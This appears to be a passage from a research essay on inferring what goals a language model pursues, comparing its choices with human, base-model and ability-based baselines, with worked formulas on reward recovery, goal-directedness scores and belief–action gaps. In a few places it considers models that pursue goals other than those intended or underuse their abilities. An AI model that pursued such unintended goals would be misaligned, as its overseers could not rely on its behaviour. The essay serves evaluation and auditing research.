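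Without such instructions, φ was 0.23 higher at low reasoning effort and 0.21 higher at medium effort than without reasoning. Reasoning may not have caused these increases, because two of the three comparisons were also between different models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini.

Murthy and colleagues also trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two sets of preference data with two training methods. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method. Itzhak and colleagues found something similar for biases. However, both of the starting models Murthy and colleagues used had already been post-trained, so the result does not isolate the influence of human text.

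The fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03 on held-out data, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The formula therefore captures something about the models' replies, but a moderately good fit does not establish that the models have these goals. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that goals taken from studies of people may not best describe language models.

The wording of the task adds to the doubt because one version asks what the expert "would be most likely to say". A model that only predicted what polite people say would therefore also receive human-like weights. Weights that differ from people's are harder to explain by copying, but they could mean that the formula is wrong for language models.

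### Training with a penalty for leaving the base model

The base model is a more direct baseline for the influence of human text. To use it, an observer needs to know how reward training changes a model's probabilities.

Developers often train a reward model to score replies by predicting which ones people would prefer, then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained only to maximise the score would end up producing only the highest-scoring text. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

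Let π₀(x) be the starting model's probability of producing text x, π(x) the probability under the model in training, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J = Σ π(x) × r(x) − b × Σ π(x) × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models match and grows as they differ more. The number b sets the strength of the penalty.

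The best possible model turns out to be

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x) = b × ln(π*(x) / π₀(x)) + b × ln Z

Substituting this for r(x) in J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J = b × ln Z − b × Σ π(x) × ln(π(x) / π*(x))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. J is therefore largest when π = π*.

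Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and exp(r(x)/b) acts as the evidence. If training starts from the base model, human text enters through the prior.

### Reading the reward back

An observer who has both models can run the formula backwards. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = b × [ln(π(A) / π(B)) − ln(π₀(A) / π₀(B))]

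Suppose the base model accepts the coin bet in 20% of runs and the post-trained model in 45%. The implied reward difference for accepting is then

b × [ln(0.45 / 0.55) − ln(0.20 / 0.80)] = b × (−0.20 + 1.39) ≈ 1.19b

Suppose b is 1, accepting earns a reward of 1.19 and refusing earns nothing. J is 0.24 if the model keeps accepting 20% of the time, 0.37 if it accepts 45% of the time and −0.42 if it always accepts. Training would therefore settle on 45%, even though always accepting would earn more reward, because the penalty for moving further from 20% outweighs the extra reward.

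The same behaviour can suggest different conclusions depending on the baseline. A model that accepts the bet in 45% of runs looks averse to losses when compared with an ideal money-maximiser, but looks as if developers trained it towards taking the bet when compared with this base model. If the base model had accepted in 70% of runs, the implied difference would be −1.05b, and training would seem to have favoured refusing.

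The same calculation can help locate the source of a bias. In this invented example, both models accept the bet more often when the prompt calls it an investment.

| Wording | Base model accepts | Post-trained model accepts | Implied reward difference for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bet" | 20% | 45% | 1.19b |
| "Investment" | 40% | 69% | 1.21b |

The implied rewards are almost equal, so post-training seems to have favoured accepting by about the same amount under both wordings, even though the effect of the wording grew from 20 to 24 percentage points. On this baseline, the wording effect comes from the base model.

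The observer doesn't need to know b to make this comparison, provided it was the same for both prompts. It also doesn't matter if the base model often doesn't answer the prompt. If it accepts in 2% of runs, refuses in 8% and writes something irrelevant in the rest, the ratio of acceptances to refusals is still 20 to 80. For longer replies, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) adds up the differences in log-probability token by token.

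### The same formula for a limited chooser

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun obtained the same formula from a theory of bounded rationality in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013). Their chooser starts with a default policy, which is what it would do without deliberating. Moving away from that policy takes information processing, which has a cost. The chooser maximises its expected utility minus b times the KL divergence from the default, so its best policy is

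p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(U(x) / b) / Z

Here p₀ is the default policy and U is the chooser's utility. The chooser mostly follows its default when processing takes a lot of effort (large b), and almost always takes the best option when processing takes little. If the default gives every option the same probability, the formula becomes the noisily rational one, with β = 1/b.

If the base model is the default policy, another possible explanation for the coin bet is that the system values accepting but has too little computation to overcome a habit of refusing that it learned from text. Halving b, which in this account is the penalty on processing, would then raise acceptance from 45% to 73%. In Korbak and colleagues' account, b is a setting that developers used during training, so giving the model more time to think when it chooses need not have this effect. The recovered quantity is a training reward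 in their account and the system's own utility in the other, and the two acceptance rates are not enough to determine which is right.

### Recovering rewards from trained models

Researchers have tested reward recovery on models whose training reward they knew. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text. They then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic text above toxic text. The recovered functions classified test sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy.

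This task was easier than finding an unknown goal because the researchers already knew to look for toxicity. Several recovered functions also performed about equally well but scored text differently, with some mostly penalizing toxic text and others mostly rewarding harmless text.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address this ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over reward functions. They used models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they paired an output o⁺ from the trained model with an output o⁻ from the starting model, and fitted

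P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R(o⁺) − R(o⁻))))

This is closely related to the base-model calculation. Suppose an observer draws one answer to the coin bet from each model and gets one acceptance and one refusal. The odds that the acceptance came from the post-trained model are (0.45 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.55), or about 3.27, and the logarithm of these odds is 1.19. With enough random pairs and a sufficiently flexible R, the fit would therefore recover the same reward difference, divided by b, without access to the models' probabilities.

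Bou and colleagues also retrained the starting model with their recovered reward. Rewards recovered from at least two of the five rounds of data reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward. The reward from the first round alone led the model to drift off topic, repeat itself and stop abruptly. For helpfulness, a less clear-cut goal, the recovered reward identified the trained model's output in only about 73% of pairs.

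The estimated distribution narrowed with more data, but some ambiguity remains. Bou and colleagues assumed that reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and if that assumption is false, the distribution could narrow around the wrong answer. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes a related method that focuses on pairs the recovered reward ranks wrongly or with little confidence.

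Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, applied the inverted formula directly to language models' probabilities. They calculated the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, using one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" had the highest reward, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

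The logarithm of the ratio can be misleading for rare words. If an answer's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-ratio is 6.9, compared with 0.81 when acceptance rises from 20% to 45%. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the answer's average probability under the two models. Acceptance then scores 0.26, and the rare answer scores less than 0.00001. To test the weighted score, they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words associated with authority, and the score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. The score is useful for finding visible changes, but it is not the reward in the formula, because it also depends on how common the answer is.

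The formula gives a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, even though nobody produced Llama by training Gemma. An implied reward is therefore not evidence that anyone trained for it or that the system pursues it. To interpret it as a training reward, an observer needs to know how the developers produced the model.

### Where the subtraction goes wrong

The base-model baseline removes everything the base and post-trained models share, not just biases copied from people. If a base model favours the last option because of its design, and the post-trained model does so equally, the implied reward does not reflect this limitation. The baseline can also remove goals. Under the persona selection model, the Assistant may be a character that the base model could already portray. If both models accept the coin bet in 45% of runs, the implied reward difference is zero, even if the Assistant has a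 lasting aversion to losses that came from pretraining.

A system's goals can also differ from what its training favoured. In the earlier example about emergency savings, rewarding one piece of cautious advice raised refusals of the coin bet from 50% to 70%. The formula gives an implied reward difference of 0.85b for refusing, although the developers never rewarded a refusal. On prompts unlike those used in training, the calculation measures how the training generalised. The system might have learned to avoid losses, to sound responsible or to please the person asking.

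The calculation assumes that training reached its optimum. If the reward would eventually have raised acceptance to 70%, but developers stopped training when it reached 45%, the true reward difference is 2.23b, but the observer estimates only 1.19b. In a more extreme case, reward training of Joselowitz and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model went badly, and the recovered reward classified text with only 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Korbak and colleagues also note that there may be no setting of a model's parameters that matches the optimum exactly, in which case training cannot reach it.

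Human text can also influence the reward itself. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it inherits some of that model's values. Among ten leading reward models, those based on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". When the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data, the difference narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. In other runs, the difference largely disappeared only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

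Subtracting the base model's log-probabilities removes the influence of human text on the starting point, but not the influence on the reward. A reward model that learned a bias against gambling from its training text might score refusals to gamble highly. The observer would then correctly conclude that the model's caution arose during post-training, but would miss that it came from human text.

Finally, the observer needs the right starting model. Developers often train a base model on example conversations before reward training, and the penalty then applies to departures from this intermediate model. An observer who compared the finished assistant with the original base model would attribute the effect of the examples to the reward. The observer also needs to give both models the same prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), "God", "Pizza" and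 "Chocolate" ranked highly in base Gemma models but not in the post-trained ones. The post-trained models had received a conversation prompt and the base models a minimal one, so the prompts may account for part of the difference.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison to look for traces of particular training data. It assumes that an auditor can query the starting model, which is realistic when a company adapts a public model but not for an assistant such as GPT-4o, whose base model OpenAI has not released.

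## How can a model's own limits be built into the baseline?

People's choices and the base model's choices are both useful baselines, but neither accounts for what the model itself can do. To account for this, an observer can test the model on the parts of a task, predict how well it would do on the whole task if it used all of that ability for a given goal, and compare the prediction with what it actually does.

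### How much of its ability does a model use?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score:

GD = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result on the task, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "predicted" is the average result the model would get by making full use of its abilities. A model that scores 1 does as well as its abilities allow, even if it is not very good at the task. A model that scores 0 does no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the observer has underestimated the model's abilities.

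The tasks take place in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of four readings by about 0.4 cm.

To find out how well each model can measure, the researchers gave it the separate task of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations. In each one, a program added some of these errors to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. With four blocks, two picked at random have a combined height of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest have 17 cm. Suppose the simulations predict 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.35 cm. Its score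 is then

(16.35 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.75

In the other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite random disruptions and distracting passages from Wikipedia, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

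The score is different from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait.

Models often do worse in long conversations, which could also have lowered the scores. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the main cause of the low scores. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level predicted from its abilities.

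A model with a low score may still have goals. If post-training taught it to keep its answers short, for example, it might stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. They also assume that the model knows how to combine the parts of the task, and that it tries at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one.

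### Applying the score to the coin bet

The model in the running example accepts, in 45% of runs, a fair coin bet that wins $6 or loses $5. Suppose an experimenter merely asks which choice has the higher average payout, and the model correctly answers "accepting" in 90% of runs. A model that aimed only at dollars and had this ability would accept about 90% of the time. Lack of ability therefore accounts for 10 of the 55 percentage points between 45% and 100%, and the other 45 points need another explanation. A random chooser would accept half the time, so the score for the goal of earning dollars is

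(45 − 50) / (90 − 50) = −0.125

The model earns slightly less than it would by choosing at random.

The same calculation works for other goals. A model that aimed never to lose money would always refuse, and it could presumably always tell which choice might lose money. This model refuses in 55% of runs, so its score for that goal is (55 − 50) / (100 − 50) = +0.10. Neither goal fits well. A goal in between, such as earning dollars with losses weighted by 1.28, makes the two choices almost equally good, so the observer would need bets with other prizes to test it.

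The 90% also depends on what counts as the model's ability. If the model answered three times and used the majority answer, it would be right about 97% of the time. In a fair comparison, the model has the same thinking time and number of attempts in both tests.

A more serious problem is that the ability test may elicit a persona or a copied answer. A question about average payouts resembles an exam question, so the model might answer it as a maths tutor but respond to the bet as a cautious adviser. The comparison would then measure the difference between two characters. The model might also give the right answer without calculating anything, because its training data included the finding that people wrongly refuse favourable bets. Mixing in unfavourable bets with unusual amounts would help reveal this. The test can also underestimate ability if the model plays somebody bad at maths.

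A better control would keep the format and change only the goal, for example by asking the model to accept or refuse the bet for a client who cares only about average winnings. If the model accepts in 90% of runs for the client, it can use what it knows to choose, and copied caution or a preference becomes a more likely explanation of the original 45%. If it accepts in only 45% of runs for the client too, it may be failing to use what it knows when it chooses.

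### Knowing without doing

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three explanations for a gap between what a model knows and what it does. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless asked, or it may represent the answer without connecting it to its choice of action. Because all three are limitations of the system, a gap that remains after an ability test is not yet evidence of a different goal.

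*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. In a game, the models had 50 presses to find the best of several buttons that paid different random amounts. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But in 64% of the cases with correct reasoning, they chose the button that had paid best so far, which the researchers count as a failure to act on that reasoning. In games with ten buttons, even the larger models tried only 65% of the buttons.

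The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the record of earlier presses, even if its rewards were low. It did this 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this tendency comes from training on text, where repeating a pattern is often the best prediction. Further training that rewarded good play narrowed the gap between reasoning and choice. Such a gap can therefore come from text prediction, even when the model copies no human bias.

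*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medical cases written by physicians. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangers. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A model could rank every case correctly and still flag few dangers because its threshold for raising an alarm is high.

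### Comparing actions with the model's own beliefs

A model may also choose badly because it is wrong about its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared a model's moves with the map it appeared to have of its surroundings. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal in square grids with walls, and it saw the whole grid as text at every step. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids.

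The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict what each cell contained from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were correct for roughly 70% of the cells and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor map, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

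This is a promising way to separate mistaken beliefs from other goals, but the 57.9% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Some matches must be due to chance, because on an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. Also, averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the true map and 82.5% on the reconstructed map, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were acting on the reconstructed map. The researchers suggest that they lost information by choosing a single most likely position for the model and for the goal. When they allowed several possible positions, more moves counted as optimal, but that would happen with almost any map.

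Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, went further with the same model. They studied 3,194 decisions on a grid where the model had to collect a key to open a door. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each situation. They then split the expected loss from each move into two parts:

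expected loss = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

The belief–action gap is how much worse the model's move is than the best move given its beliefs. The value of perfect information is how much the model could gain from being given its exact location.

Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to the goal being on its right and 40% to it being on its left. A step towards the goal is worth 1 and a step away is worth 0. On average, going right is worth 0.6 and going left is worth 0.4. With perfect information, the model would get 1. If the model goes left, its expected loss is 0.6, of which 0.2 is the belief–action gap and 0.4 is the value of perfect information.

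The researchers measured both parts before the model reasoned, by forcing an immediate move, and again after it had reasoned.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs better, but those beliefs were less precise. The researchers could decode its exact position in 13% of new situations, down from 35% before reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model choose its moves but not work out where it was.

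The size of the gap depends on the estimated values, which predicted the model's moves poorly. In new situations, they predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. A large gap may therefore mean that the model acted against its own values, or that the researchers estimated those values wrongly. The researchers also estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

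In a related experiment, replacing the model's actual moves with optimal ones raised the accuracy of the fitted values from 45.4% to 96.0%. The model's internal activity apparently contained enough information to support better choices than the model made. But the fitting procedure used examples of the optimal moves, so it may have supplied some of the knowledge.

In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues note that a separate question may draw out information that the model did not use when it moved. The ability test for the coin bet has the same problem.

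Other results suggest that the written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. The model's preferred move changed 682 times while it was reasoning, but its answers about its situation also switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that its second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had been less than 70% sure of its final move, and switched 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. Pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push did.

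### Inferring the limit together with the goal

An observer can also try to infer a model's limits from its choices, without a separate ability test. The noisily rational formula is a poor tool for this because it reflects how good an option is but not how hard it is to find. Suppose a model can pay $5 now to unlock a certain $8 later. A planner that looks one step ahead sees only the cost and refuses, while one that looks two steps ahead accepts. The formula predicts the same acceptance rate for both planners as it does for a $3 gift.

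Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace the noise with a computation budget, such as the number of steps a planner looks ahead. The budget is unknown and can vary, so the observer adds up the possibilities:

P(choice | goal) = Σ P(budget) × P(choice | goal, budget)

The observer then looks for the goal and the spread of budgets that together make the observed choices most likely. This takes little extra computation for planners that improve their answer step by step, because running the planner once with the largest budget also gives its answer for every smaller budget.

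The method was first tested on simulated agents in a maze with five exits of different value. Each agent had a planning budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, which the method inferred almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the noisily rational formula. Its remaining errors seemed to come from wrong estimates of what the exits were worth. Even though the agents planned exactly as the method assumed, their goals were harder to infer than their limits.

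The improvement was much smaller on chess games between real people, where the method predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best existing approach. The inferred budgets still made sense, since they were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) infers goals from failed plans by modeling the agent's planning as limited. The simulated agent searches for a while, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then plans again. It might use its only key on a door near a blue gem, then find that it needs another key to reach the gem. The method can still infer that the blue gem was its goal.

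Eight people also judged the agent's goal in ten examples, in six of which it took an inefficient route or failed. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the method's and at 0.51 with those of a noisily rational baseline. But the method was not always more accurate. Three quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the correct gem first in 74% of cases, compared with 80% for a version of the baseline that had seen the paths in advance. The method also needs a list of possible goals, and the tests used lists of three to twenty.

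A computation budget explains little about the coin bet, which has only two outcomes and requires no looking ahead. It would matter more for an agent that managed investments over many steps. Even there, the observer has to assume that the agent searches through possible futures in a known way, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to Jacob and colleagues' approach. A language model that mostly continues familiar text may not search at all.

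### Consistent and random errors

If a model pursues the wrong goal, one might expect it to fail in the same way each time, whereas a confused model would fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

"Bias" here means the part of the error that remains after averaging over many runs, not a cognitive bias. Variance is the part that changes from run to run. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence".

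They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. A larger share of the error was random on questions where the models reasoned for longer. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones.

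Longer reasoning may not have caused the randomness, since models reason for longer on harder questions. The random share was also higher in the longer runs of a single question, but a run may be long because the model got stuck. Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced the random share in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues more broadly that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion.

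For the coin bet, count accepting as 1 and refusing as 0, and treat accepting as correct. With an acceptance rate of 45%, the squared error is

0.55 = (1 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.3025 + 0.2475

so 45% of the error is random. Averaging the answers from many runs would remove the second term but leave the first. The consistent part could still come from a copied aversion to losses, a real one, or a persistent mistake about the odds.

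The random share of the error also depends heavily on how good the model is. If the model accepted the bet in 90% of runs, its error would fall to 0.10, of which 0.09 would be random. It would be much better at earning money, but its "error-incoherence" would double to 90%. The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a similar point with a model whose errors are tiny but mostly random, and adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

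Another objection in the post is that consistent errors caused by a lack of ability differ from those caused by a tendency to do something else. One of the researchers replied below the post that a model with mostly random errors would at least not pursue a wrong goal consistently across runs. Another accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The narrower term fits the evidence better, because a model's errors can look partly random even when each character it portrays pursues a steady aim. This would happen if, for example, the model portrayed a bold character in 45% of runs and a cautious one in the rest.

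Hägele and colleagues also divide the consistent part of a model's error into two kinds. The model may depart from what its training rewarded, or its training may have rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. If the rewards accidentally made the model cautious about money, better training on the same rewards would make it more consistently cautious.

### Which baseline answers which question?

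The right baseline depends on the question. The table lists four questions, the baseline that suits each, and that baseline's result for the coin bet.

| Question | Compare the model with | Result for the coin bet |
|---|---|---|
| What did training favour? | The same model before that training | Accepting, if the earlier model accepted in 20% of runs |
| What is the Assistant after? | The best choice for each possible goal, given the Assistant's measured abilities | Not dollars alone, which would predict 90% |
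| What would the system do with more computation? | A planner with a limited budget, then the model itself with a larger one | Close to 100% if it is a dollar-maximiser short of computation |
| What will it do in use? | Its own record in similar conditions | About 45% |

Comparing the model with an earlier version removes any goal the earlier version already had, so this is the wrong baseline for the Assistant's goals. For those, the observer should keep the Assistant persona fixed in both the ability test and the choice, and check several wordings and amounts. This still leaves open whether a goal of the Assistant is also a goal of the system.

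An experimenter can often give a model more computation. An inferred computation budget is most useful when that is too expensive, or when the observer wants to predict what a later, more capable version would do. If extra thinking leaves the choice unchanged, as it largely did in Kraishan's tests, a shortage of computation is a poor explanation for that choice.

An observer may not need to infer a model's goal to predict what it will do in use. A company that lets the model handle small bets can expect it to accept about 45% of bets like the one tested, whatever its reason for refusing the rest. That rate becomes less useful when conditions change, and then it matters whether the refusals come from a phrase in the prompt or a lasting aversion to losses.

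An observer can mistake a copied bias for a goal. In one of Arghal and colleagues' tests, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves led towards it. The researchers guess that the model had learned from text that keys usually bring progress in games. An observer who fitted a reward function to these moves might instead conclude that the model values keys, and expect it to collect them in other tasks or resist leaving them behind. A direct test would be to make the useless key harder to reach and see whether the model still goes after it.

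The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real goal because it came from human text. People also learn many of their aims from others and still act on them. If the Assistant learned from cautious characters in books to avoid losses, it could still avoid them in every investment it handled. To check, an experimenter could test how hard the model works toward the suspected goal. In a version of the block task where measuring takes effort, a model that cares especially about losses should measure more carefully to avoid losing $5 than to gain $5.

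How much evidence an observer should demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If overlooking a real goal would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of a real goal exceeds 10%. In the earlier example, which used invented probabilities, the chance that the model's refusals reflected a preference was 29% after the coin bet. That would be enough to justify precautions, even though a copied bias was still the more likely explanation.
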